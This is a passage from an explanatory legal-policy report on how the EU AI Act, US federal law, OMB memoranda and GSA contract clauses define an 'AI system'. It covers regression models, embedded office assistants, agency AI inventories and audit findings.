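3. An office that uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for a benefit is adjusting a model that makes decisions, so the Act covers its software.

The third step is the weakest, because a frozen regression makes no adjustments once it is in use. The argument works only if "adjustments" includes the original fitting of the model. That is a fair reading because the Commission emphasizes the building phase so heavily, but the text doesn't require it.

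The mathematics gives ICCL better support. To fit the credit score, the bank's computer looks for the three numbers that make this total as large as possible:

*L* = Σ [*d* log *p* + (1 − *d*) log(1 − *p*)]

The sum runs over all past loans. For each loan, *d* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability of default that the formula gives. Searching for the largest *L* is optimization. The resulting formula is a predictive model that the bank uses to decide on loans. A tool that made the search faster would fit paragraph 42 well, but the finished score fits the Commission's description of supervised learning, with the record of who defaulted serving as the labels. Engineers also train neural networks by optimizing a total of this kind, so excluding everything produced by optimization would remove nearly all machine learning from the Act.

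ICCL also relies on recital 12, under which an AI system goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three is enough, and regression involves both learning and modelling. The Commission accepts that the excluded methods can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing. That position is hard to reconcile with the recital.

The second reading should therefore prevail, and logistic regression used to score loan applicants or benefit claims is probably an AI system. Otherwise the Act would list assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exclude one of the most common ways of doing it. Until a court decides, a bank could still rely on paragraph 42 in good faith.

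### Rules that people write

Hand-written rules are harder to classify than regression because the Act itself is inconsistent about them. Recital 12 excludes rules defined only by people, but it includes knowledge-based systems, whose rules usually come from people. Data Protection Report says the guidelines repeat and enlarge this contradiction. Their examples suggest that the definition excludes "basic" rules and includes complex ones, whoever wrote them, but the Commission draws no clear line between the two.

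The eligibility calculator from the four-program test shows how small the difference between basic data processing and an AI system may be. A programmer could write the benefit rules as a fixed sequence of "if" statements, which looks like basic data processing. She could instead store the same rules in a table and add an inference engine, a general-purpose program that finds the rules that apply and chains them together. Many expert systems work this way, and the European Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI. Because the Commission wants each assessment to consider a system's "specific architecture and functionality", the second version is much more likely to count as an AI system. A family assessed by it would therefore have a better chance of getting an explanation, even though both versions would give them the same answer.

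*How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) calls the result a "regulatory cliff", because software gets either the whole label or none of it. It proposes a sliding scale on which the most adaptable and autonomous systems would get the closest scrutiny. A scale would make the threshold less abrupt, but it would not help the family, because the eligibility calculator would rank at the bottom and get the least scrutiny.

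The law firm Linklaters, in *EU*, agrees that the guidelines leave a large grey area but doubts that this matters much. It argues that the Act's main duties apply to narrow categories of use, and that software sophisticated enough for those uses will often clearly be AI. Outside those categories, it considers whether software counts as AI "largely academic". This argument is persuasive for face recognition but less so for credit scores and welfare benefits, where simple methods are common and the consequences for people are serious. The grey area therefore overlaps with the uses lawmakers cared about most.

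Data Protection Report advises companies to rely little on the definition. They can set aside traditional software that has no AI add-ons and plays no part in automated decisions. For everything else, they should start with how the software is used. If a practice might fall under one of the Act's prohibitions, where fines reach 7% of worldwide turnover, a company should document why the practice is lawful rather than argue that the software isn't AI. Otherwise, it should check the definition only after finding that the use is on the high-risk list. A company that follows this advice applies the second filter first and treats the definition mainly as a possible reason the rules don't apply.

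### Would firms choose worse methods to stay outside?

If simple methods are exempt, a firm might choose one just to avoid the law. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, raised this risk in *Wired* while the European Parliament was still debating the Act. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* reports that she objected to limiting the definition of AI to "complex" machine learning, which could leave systems without oversight. She also warned that a poor definition could push companies and governments toward "the second-best system" or the third-best.

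For example, suppose a lender's neural network predicts defaults much better than a table of average default rates by postcode. The network is clearly an AI system, while the table arguably counts as a simple prediction system because it only reports averages. If complying with the high-risk rules costs more than the extra accuracy is worth, the lender has a reason to use the table. It would then treat everyone in a postcode alike, make more mistakes, and owe applicants less under the Act than if it had used the network.

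Switching to simpler software may sometimes benefit a rejected applicant, who may be better off with a short formula she can read and dispute than with a slightly more accurate network that nobody can explain. But the exclusions are based on weak performance (paragraph 49) and long use (paragraph 42) rather than readability.

Bryson's warning is a prediction based on incentives, which are still fairly small because the 2026 amendments moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The final definition also has no complexity test, and Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, called the Act "rock-solid". Any pressure to use second-best systems now comes mostly from the guidelines, which the Commission could revise without changing the Act.

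### Two cases from Sofia

The first two cases to test the Act at the Court of Justice both come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. In each, the judges asked for a preliminary ruling, which means they paused the case and sent questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

The first, C-806/24, began when the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision under Article 86 of the AI Act, as Inside Global Tech explains. That article gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision is based on a high-risk AI system and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

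The Sofia court sent 17 questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Some are about transparency, such as whether the customer can find out which algorithm produced the invoice and what went into it, whether a court can demand the source code, and whether a human judge must be able to review the result. Many of the others are about ordinary consumer law, including whether a company may base a termination fee on the standard monthly price when the customer agreed to a lower promotional one.

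None of the 17 questions is about whether the billing software is an AI system. If the software only applies a price list, it almost certainly isn't one under the guidelines. One disputed charge is the difference between the standard and promotional prices multiplied by the months left on the contract, which a customer could check by hand. Even if the software were an AI system, Article 86 would apply only if it were also high-risk.

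Parsa, a Brussels lawyer who wrote a note on the case, argues that automating contract decisions calls for stronger protection of fundamental rights. That may be right, but the argument concerns automation in general, and Article 86 covers only automation that counts as high-risk AI.

The customer may not need the AI Act to win a dispute over the fee. On October 8, 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in two Romanian telecoms disputes that national courts can strike out disproportionate termination fees as unfair contract terms, according to NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026). The ruling is based on consumer law, which applies whether a person or a computer calculated the fee.

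The second case, C-245/25, is between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. An expert witness used software to prepare the report on which the court would base its judgment. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* says the program does actuarial arithmetic, but MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) says it simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. MLex's version fits better with a question about whether the expert took account of the facts "in objective reality". The software was made for a market outside the EU. The expert adapted it to European standards and checked its results against his own knowledge.

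The Sofia court asked ten questions this time. The first was whether the term "high-risk AI system" covers a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert write a report for a court. The court also asked how much the expert must check by hand, and whether he must account for every calculation, even elementary ones. In the last two questions, it asked whether a court can seek a ruling on parts of the Act that don't apply yet, and whether the Act applies to legal relationships that began before it took effect.

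EU Law Radar focuses on the second filter, the Act's high-risk list. The list covers AI that assists a judicial authority, and a court's expert isn't one, although an error in the expert's software could still end up in the judgment. But the definition of an AI system may exclude the software before the list matters. A simulator that applies physicists' equations of motion follows rules written by humans. The Commission also excludes physics simulations that use machine learning only to run faster. The case for calling the program AI would be much stronger if it had learned from records of past crashes.

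In both cases, the Sofia judges wrote about "automated" outcomes and artificial intelligence almost interchangeably. This is understandable, because a person disputing a bill or an expert report wants to know how a machine produced the figure, whatever technique it used. But the Act distinguishes between the two, and the judges mostly did not do so in their questions.

The Court may never rule on the definition. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet. Article 86 wasn't due to apply until August 2026, long after the Sofia court sent its questions. Inside Global Tech had expected a ruling in the Yettel case by mid-2026, but both cases appear to be still pending as of December.

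### The duty to teach staff about AI

One duty in the Act depends only on the definition of an AI system. Article 4, as enacted, required every provider and deployer of an AI system to ensure that its staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. A *provider* develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The duty and the definition both began to apply on February 2, 2025.

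An architect's office with five employees and a trained spam filter was therefore a deployer with a training duty. Yet the European Commission says in its guidelines that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. This is accurate only if one counts requirements on systems and ignores Article 4, which applies to the people who supply and use them.

The 2026 amendments weakened the AI literacy duty but didn't narrow its scope. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and national governments must help them, and the Commission must also publish practical examples. Lawmakers said that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and especially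 burdened smaller ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* lists the revised duty among the provisions that apply to all AI systems.

Lawmakers could have answered the same complaint by limiting the old duty to high-risk uses, which would have exempted the architects and left a firm obligation on employers that use AI to choose staff. Instead, they kept the duty for everyone but weakened it. The new Article 4 does tell companies to consider the context and the people on whom they will use the system, so the hiring manager's employer should do more than the architects, who could probably comply with a short note about the spam filter. But it would be much harder for an inspector to prove that the employer had done too little, because the law sets no level of knowledge that the hiring manager has to reach.

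## When one AI component makes the whole product an AI system

The architects' spam filter probably came inside an email program. Their duty to train staff is the same whether the AI system is the filter or the whole program, because the office uses both. The distinction matters more for duties that concern the product itself, such as a rule about what its purchase contract must contain. US federal agencies have faced this problem since 2022, and the regulated unit now differs depending on whether they are buying AI, using it or reporting it.

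### A broad clause and a broad exclusion

The problem comes from the definition of an AI system in the U.S. Congress' *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which covers any software or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using machine learning or another form of AI. The machine learning can be "dynamic or static", so a model that stays frozen after release counts, though it might not in Vietnam. The definition covers both software built mainly for AI and existing systems with an added AI capability.

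The rules cover the whole product even if only one component uses AI. An accounting program with 200 functions becomes an AI system as soon as one of them uses a trained model, for example to predict which department should pay an invoice.

A little arithmetic shows how far this reaches. Suppose each function in a program has a 1% chance of using a trained model, independently of the others. The chance that a program with *n* functions has at least one such function is

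1 − 0.99^*n*

which is about 10% for 10 functions, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. In practice AI functions tend to cluster in the same programs, which lowers these figures. But a large program can still easily become an AI system while 99% of what it does involves no AI.

The next clause excludes most of the software that the first one covers. Under it, an AI system does not include "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and the two examples are a word processor and a map navigation system. Congress didn't define "common" or "embedded", but most programs on an office computer are common commercial products by any ordinary meaning. The definition still covers software built mainly for AI, plus unusual or custom-made software with some AI in it.

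Neither clause has much to do with risk. A popular personnel package that ranks job applicants is arguably a common commercial product, like a map program, although its mistakes can deny people jobs. A custom program that sorts an agency's photographs by subject is still covered.

The exclusion applies only where the Act uses the term "AI system", as it does in the duty concerning purchase contracts. The duty to keep an inventory refers instead to "artificial intelligence use cases", and Congress defined "artificial intelligence" using the five descriptions in section 238(g), without excluding common products. An agency can therefore buy a word processor that does not count as an AI system and still have to report that its staff use AI in it.

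The contract duty expires in December 2027, but the definition may stay in use after that. Federal officials have already used it for a procurement clause, and H.R. 8516, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would copy both the definition and the exclusion into the research statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401.

### Two questions for a buyer

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, had to turn the Act into purchasing rules. Its current version is memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). An agency that wants to know whether the exclusion applies to a product should ask two questions:

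1. Is the product widely available to the public for commercial use, or is it specialized, customized for the agency or hard for the public to get?
2. Does the product have substantial purposes or functions other than AI, or is AI a primary purpose?

OMB tells agencies to assess both factors, so a product is presumably exempt only if it is both widely available and has substantial purposes other than AI. The table shows the four possible combinations. Only the word processor example comes from OMB.

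| | Substantial non-AI purposes | AI is a primary purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely available** | Excluded: a word processor that corrects grammar | Covered: a chatbot on general sale |
| **Specialized or customized** | Covered: a benefits case-management system with one AI search function | Covered: a fraud-detection model built for the agency |

*OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) explains to government contractors that the policies target software used primarily for its AI, rather than software that happens to include some. This summarizes the top row well but is misleading for the case-management system, whose AI is incidental. That system is still covered because the public can't buy it.

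Excel seems to meet both parts of the exclusion easily. Anyone can buy it, and it does arithmetic and draws charts without AI. If an agency buys Excel with an AI assistant in the side pane, the exclusion covers the assistant along with the rest of the product.

The second question gets harder as the assistant becomes more prominent. OMB contrasts substantial non-AI purposes with AI as "a primary purpose", but a product can have both. If an office suite's maker advertises an assistant in every program, people can still use the suite to write letters without it. In its example, OMB says that word processing software "primarily used for its AI functionality" would likely be covered, which shifts the test from what the product is for to how people use it. Two agencies could therefore buy the same word processor and correctly reach opposite answers, and neither could be sure when buying it how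 its staff would use it.

A supplier could also change whether the memorandum applies by changing how it sells its software. Microsoft has offered its assistant both bundled with its office programs and under a separate paid license. An agency that buys the separate license is buying a product whose primary purpose is AI, so the memorandum probably applies. If similar software comes bundled with the suite, the agency can treat it as part of a word processor and a spreadsheet.

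The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025. It also applies to older contracts if the agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date. Agencies make the assessment when they buy. If an update adds an AI assistant partway through a contract, the two-part test does not require the agency to repeat the assessment.

For covered products, the same OMB memorandum requires agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable, include contract terms that make it easier to change suppliers, and secure the right to monitor performance regularly. Contracts must also permanently forbid the use of nonpublic agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. These requirements do not apply to excluded products, although general federal rules on privacy and purchasing still do.

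The exclusion suits some of these duties better than others. Making an agency test a spelling checker before buying a word processor would waste time. But a supplier could train a model on confidential drafts from a word processor as easily as on drafts from a separate chatbot. The exclusion exempts the word processor, even though agency staff probably type far more of their drafts there.

The memorandum also excludes AI that a contractor uses "incidentally", meaning at its own option. For example, it doesn't cover a consultant's use of a chatbot to draft a report for an agency if the contract didn't call for a chatbot.

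### Regulating the function instead of the product

On the same day as the purchasing memorandum, OMB issued a second one with a different scope, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It covers the use of AI, and its requirements apply to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", not to the whole information system around it. The memorandum repeats the Act's definition of an AI system, including the exclusion for common commercial products, but doesn't use that term to set its scope. AI functions in a word processor therefore appear to be covered.

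Suppose the hiring manager with the 200 applicants works for a federal agency. When the agency buys her spreadsheet program, the exclusion probably exempts the program and its assistant. If she asks the assistant to rank the applicants, M-25-21 covers the ranking function but not the program's ordinary arithmetic. If she uses her own formula instead, the memorandum doesn't apply to the ranking because no AI function played a part in it. This is a better result than under the made-up hiring rule, which could have required 200 notices about an assistant she never used.

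It doesn't solve every case. If the assistant writes the formula and the spreadsheet applies it without using a model, the ranking is arguably still "reliant on AI", but an official could reasonably decide otherwise.

OMB is clearer than the European Commission about simple methods. Under one of the instructions it adds to section 238(g), no system is "too simple" to qualify because it has few parameters or uses a particular type of model. A credit score fitted by logistic regression would therefore count, but the eligibility calculator would not, because OMB excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". The memorandum doesn't help a family refused a benefit by the calculator, even if the same refusal by a fitted model would give them a right to human review.

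Applying the rules to the AI function rather than the whole product also limits what an agency has to give up. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the required safeguards, the agency must stop using the AI function, but it can keep the rest of the program if the supplier has provided a way to turn that function off.

The drawback is that an office suite may contain dozens of functions, and nobody benefits from a formal assessment of each one. OMB deals with this through a second filter, applying the demanding safeguards only to *high-impact* AI. This is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to jobs and credit, government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

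Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, including federal hiring, medical diagnosis and treatment, and decisions about who can get a federal benefit. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing. The agency has to test a high-impact use before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, seek feedback, and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human. Small pilot projects are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive particular safeguards.

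The hiring manager's ranking would probably qualify. She moved two names in the assistant's list and invited the top ten, so it would be hard to argue that the list wasn't a principal basis for her choice.

### What counts as a principal basis

Other cases are less clear, and many now depend on the phrase "a principal basis". Under the Biden administration, the extra safeguards applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, which is an easier test to meet. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the old test, 175 kept a flag and 32 lost it, while eight others gained one. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not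 the principal basis for a decision.

Most of the flagged uses remained after the change, but the lost ones weren't trivial. They included machine learning that sorts threats by urgency at FBI field offices. An agent may make every final decision in such a case, but the order of the queue affects which threats anyone looks at first.

Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies put 110 uses in a new category for AI that is presumed to be high-impact but that the agency has determined is not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, said officials often can't tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, because most such systems inform a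 person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a lot of embedded AI. An assistant that summarizes a claimant's letter is part of the process, and the tool that sorted the letter into the right inbox may be too. Because office assistants are widely used, the test would also need a limit based on how much the AI contributed, which would bring back part of the difficulty she wanted to avoid.

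OMB has made the phrase harder to apply by wording it in two ways. M-25-21 requires the output to be "a principal basis" for the decision, but a footnote in the purchasing memorandum paraphrases this as "the primary basis". A ranking can be one of several principal bases, alongside the manager's own judgment, but a decision can have only one primary basis. An official who relies on the footnote will therefore treat fewer uses as covered.

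This can matter to patients at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In June 2026, the VA's inspector general reported that the department had not designated its AI chatbots as high-impact, although staff used them in clinical care (Nextgov/FCW, *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, 2026). After an earlier warning from the inspector general in January, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions.

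That defense is weaker than it sounds. According to OMB, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, and diagnosis and treatment are on the list of presumed uses. But OMB accepts that AI may be involved in a listed activity without its output being a principal basis for anything. Whether the chatbots count as high-impact therefore depends on how clinicians use them. The same chatbot's output is more likely to be a principal basis for a decision if a doctor starts with its summary than if the doctor forms an opinion first and then checks it with the chatbot.

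### Counting uses

The annual inventory counts a third unit, the use. The 2025 instructions, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), define a *use case* as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency carry out its mission, make better decisions or provide the public with a benefit. The statutory exclusion doesn't apply to the inventory, so in principle an agency had to list every such scenario in every common program.

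OMB decided that it had become "impracticable" for agencies to report all AI in off-the-shelf commercial products individually, but that the statute didn't let them leave these uses out altogether. As a compromise, it listed twenty common uses that an agency can certify collectively, reporting each one once however many offices have it. They include drafting documents, transcribing meetings, sorting email, writing computer code and unlocking a phone by face recognition. Two others are AI tools in word processors and route planning in map applications, which match the two products that Congress used to illustrate its exclusion. An agency can therefore buy a product without the rules applying to a feature, yet still have to report its staff's use of that feature.

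Agencies must list all other uses individually, whether the AI stands alone or is embedded in another system, apart from exceptions such as national security systems and basic research. When in doubt, they should include a use. They must also list any high-impact use individually, even if it resembles one of the twenty common uses. This last requirement seems to have had some effect. The VA's high-impact entries include summarizing clinical data and detecting unusual behavior on its network, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). These resemble two of the common uses, summarizing long reports and managing cybersecurity.

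The arrangement is sensible, because it spares agencies thousands of entries about grammar checkers but still subjects the underlying model to scrutiny when someone uses it for something serious. But it relies on an agency's AI office finding out about the serious use. If the hiring manager's agency has certified that its staff use AI tools in office software, it may not occur to anyone to ask whether she has started using them to rank applicants.

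Collective certification also hides how widely a tool is used. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. If those employees use it for first drafts, their agency can certify that use with a single entry. Yet 102 of the individually listed uses run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, by Government Executive's count. A widely used tool can therefore appear many times in one part of the inventory and take up only a few standard lines in another.

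### The totals for 2024 and 2025

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reported | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses flagged for extra safeguards | 351 | 445 |
| Share flagged | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Test for the flag | "Control or significantly influence" an outcome | "A principal basis" for a decision or action |
| NASA's entries | 18 | 425 |

Even the growth rate depends on the starting count. Government Executive reported a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses, while FedScoop and Brookings put it at about 70%. PYMNTS gives the higher baseline of 2,133 in *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 1,757 figure is probably an earlier, less complete count for the same year.

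NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase from 2,133. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI hadn't changed much, and that it had begun reporting research and development projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51%. Some of that rise must also come from clearer instructions and more diligent reporting, but nobody has separated their effect from that of real adoption.

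The totals also don't show how much commercial AI agencies use. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has separate lists of individual and consolidated uses for 2025, but only an individual list for 2024. Comparing the two years' individual lists could show a fall in office AI even if the agency had only moved it to the consolidated list.

The VA reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services had the most uses overall, with 447, but labeled very few of them high-impact. Several agencies revised their inventories around April 2026, when high-impact uses had to meet the safeguards or stop, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Without that information,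 outsiders can't check whether agencies applied the safeguards, though its absence doesn't prove that agencies skipped them.

### What auditors found missing

Agencies compile these inventories themselves, and auditors have found errors in them from the start. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

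The most detailed evidence concerns the tax agency, the IRS. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the agency's internal inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Most of these uses were new, but 43 had begun before the first inventory and were added only in 2023 or later, so part of the apparent growth came from finding AI the IRS already had. The auditors also found AI tools missing from the inventory, including several that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases.

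Definitions also affected the count. IRS officials told GAO that the definition of AI was a "moving target". The IRS removed some entries after deciding that they didn't involve AI, and split others because one "use" turned out to be several. Government-wide instructions required agencies to include every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. A formula like the bank's credit score could therefore be in the inventory one year and out of it the next, even if nobody had changed it.

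The public inventory shows even less. In December 2024 it listed 49 uses at the IRS, while the internal inventory listed 107. Agencies could withhold sensitive uses, some research and some common commercial products, so the difference doesn't mean that the IRS broke the rules.

Other agencies have had more basic problems. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. At the Department of Agriculture, inspectors could not verify that a list of 82 operational uses was complete, because the department relied on staff to report their own uses once a year. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) also reports that the department had not carried out or documented the required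 review for eight uses that looked likely to be high-impact. The inspectors deliberately chose these eight, where a review mattered most, so the result is weak evidence about the other 74.

They also found that 73 of the 82 uses had gone into operation without an authorization to operate, the formal approval that every federal information system needs after a security review. Because these approvals apply to systems and the inventory lists uses, officials have to work out which system each use belongs to.

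The department agreed to all four of the inspectors' recommendations, and two of the steps it promised should help it find embedded AI. One is a checklist for every technology purchase that records whether the product contains AI and whether anyone has assessed its impact. The checklist would catch an assistant that the department buys, but not one added by an update to software it already has. To cover such updates, the department told the USDA Office of Inspector General that it would develop a process for reviewing already authorized systems when someone adds AI to them, which it estimated it would complete by December 31, 2026.

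## AI definitions in contracts and insurance policies

An agency can use a purchasing checklist to find out that a product contains AI, but the contract sets the supplier's obligations. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts open to the whole US government, wrote three versions of its AI clause 552.239-7001 in less than seven months, each with a different trigger. The second version exempted AI embedded in a word processor, while the third expressly covers it.

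### Two drafts of one clause

The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, told government contracting officers to include the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Under the clause, a supplier could use only American AI systems, could not train models on government data, and had to disclose every AI system it used to perform the contract.

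GSA didn't define "capabilities", but it defined "AI system" by adopting the definition in the 2022 Act on federal AI, along with that Act's exclusion for common commercial products. A word processor with an AI assistant could therefore trigger the clause as an AI capability without being an AI system, the subject of most of the duties. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* read the draft as covering AI a contractor used in its own work as well as AI it supplied to the government.

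Contractors objected strongly, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). On June 17 GSA published a second draft, which required contracting officers to insert the clause whenever a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, would process government data. The draft exempted LLMs "embedded in a common commercial product" and LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase.

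| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The contract is for "AI capabilities" | An LLM will process government data |
| Technology | Any AI system under the 2022 Act | LLMs only |
| What it leaves out | Common commercial products, through the definition of an AI system | LLMs embedded in common commercial products; incidental LLM functions |
| Contracts it could enter | GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated offers | All contracts that GSA administers |
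| What the supplier must disclose | All AI systems used in the work, within 30 days of award | All LLMs "used or made available", within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets another date |

The June trigger matches the risk more closely, because GSA wanted to stop government information from leaking through AI products, and a model that never receives that information can't leak it. But narrowing the clause from AI to LLMs also excluded some software that poses the same risk. A supplier could run a fraud-detection model on an agency's claims records and keep copies of them, and the June clause would not apply because the model produces scores instead of language.

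The data test was also easier to meet than it looked. As Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* points out, "government data" included the model's outputs as well as what the government put in. If a contractor typed only public statistics into a chatbot, the reply was still government data, because an LLM had generated it in performance of the contract. On that reading, almost any use of an LLM on the contract would meet the trigger.

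### The contractors' objections

GSA asked the public whether the new trigger resolved earlier complaints about breadth. The fullest reply on this point is the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), submitted on August 3. The Coalition, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, argued that four terms in the trigger and its exceptions had no usable test.

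Other software often cleans, splits or searches a document before any of it reaches the model, and the draft didn't settle whether "processed by" covers those steps. The Coalition wanted to count only data submitted directly to the part of the model that generates answers. It also expected cautious officials to insert the clause whenever they were unsure, especially in long-term contracts under which agencies place many later orders. It asked GSA to require a written finding first, which is a good idea because it makes somebody look at the facts. The narrow reading of "processed by" is harder to defend, because a search component that keeps an index of an agency's documents can expose them just as the model can.

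BSA, which represents software companies, had a related worry that the definition of an LLM system might cover an ordinary search engine just because a language model used its results. This was because the definition mentioned "retrieval mechanisms" and "knowledge bases".

Federal purchasing rules already define a "commercial product", but not a "common" one. GSA took the undefined word from the 2022 Act. The draft's examples, a word processor and a map navigation system, suggest consumer software. The Coalition asked whether a large business platform with an AI assistant would qualify, and when a new tool becomes common.

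The Coalition pointed out that the word "embedded" might limit the exception to products that contain a model, and exclude those that send requests to a model on someone else's servers through a programming interface (API), even though the risk is the same. Many office assistants send requests this way, so a strict reader could have denied the exception to the word processor that GSA gave as an example.

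Contracting officers had no rule for deciding when an LLM function was "incidental" to a purchase. The Coalition proposed exempting AI tools that a contractor uses to prepare professional work if the contract doesn't call for AI and the government hasn't specified a tool.

Some of the Coalition's proposed changes would have made the exception so wide that the clause covered almost nothing. It asked GSA to replace "common commercial product" with the existing term "commercial product", and "embedded in" with "used with, integrated into, or embedded in". Federal rules define commercial products broadly enough to include most software on general sale, so this wording would have exempted an LLM whenever somebody used it with such a product.

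### A consultant's report under both drafts

Suppose a consulting firm has a GSA contract to explain why an agency's vehicles cost so much to run. The contract doesn't mention AI. A consultant at the firm pastes the agency's repair records into her word processor, asks the built-in assistant to draft the findings, corrects the draft and delivers it.

On the simplest reading of the March draft, her contract would not include the clause, because the agency is buying a report rather than AI capabilities. On Jenner & Block's broader reading, it would, because she used AI to do the work. Even then, she would probably have nothing to disclose, because the word processor is a common commercial product and so not an AI system. If she had pasted the same records into a chatbot's website, her firm would have had to disclose the chatbot.

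Under the June draft, an LLM has clearly processed government data, so her firm needs an exception. The assistant is embedded in a common commercial product if "embedded" includes a feature that runs on the vendor's servers. It is incidental if the test is what the agency asked for, but perhaps not if the test is how much of the report the assistant wrote. She would probably have been exempt, but her firm would have needed a lawyer to confirm this. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* warned contractors about a nearly identical situation, in which a firm uses an outside LLM internally to prepare its deliverables.

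The contracting officer also had to decide before the work began whether an LLM "will" process government data, but a consultant may not know at that point which tools she will use months later.

If the exceptions failed, her firm would have taken on duties it could hardly perform. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain to companies that might have no contract with the government. The firm would have had to get the maker of its word processor and the developer of the model behind the assistant to accept federal terms or attest that they had met them. The Coalition said the big model providers use standard terms and don't negotiate with each customer.

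### The final clause

GSA issued the final text of the clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19. They can also choose to add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

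The new trigger in the GSA's AI contract clause depends on what the government is buying. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), lists the products: LLMs, chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems, document or productivity tools that contain an LLM, and similar systems in which the LLM is "a material feature". The clause applies only if government data also goes into or comes out of the LLM. It is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses LLMs only in its internal systems, or if the government neither requires nor uses a product's LLM functions and no government data passes through them.

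| | Consultant drafts a report with an office assistant | Agency buys the same word processor for its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Probably outside | Unclear whether the clause applies; the word processor itself is not an "AI system" |
| June draft | Probably exempt, under two undefined exceptions | Exempt, if the assistant counts as "embedded" |
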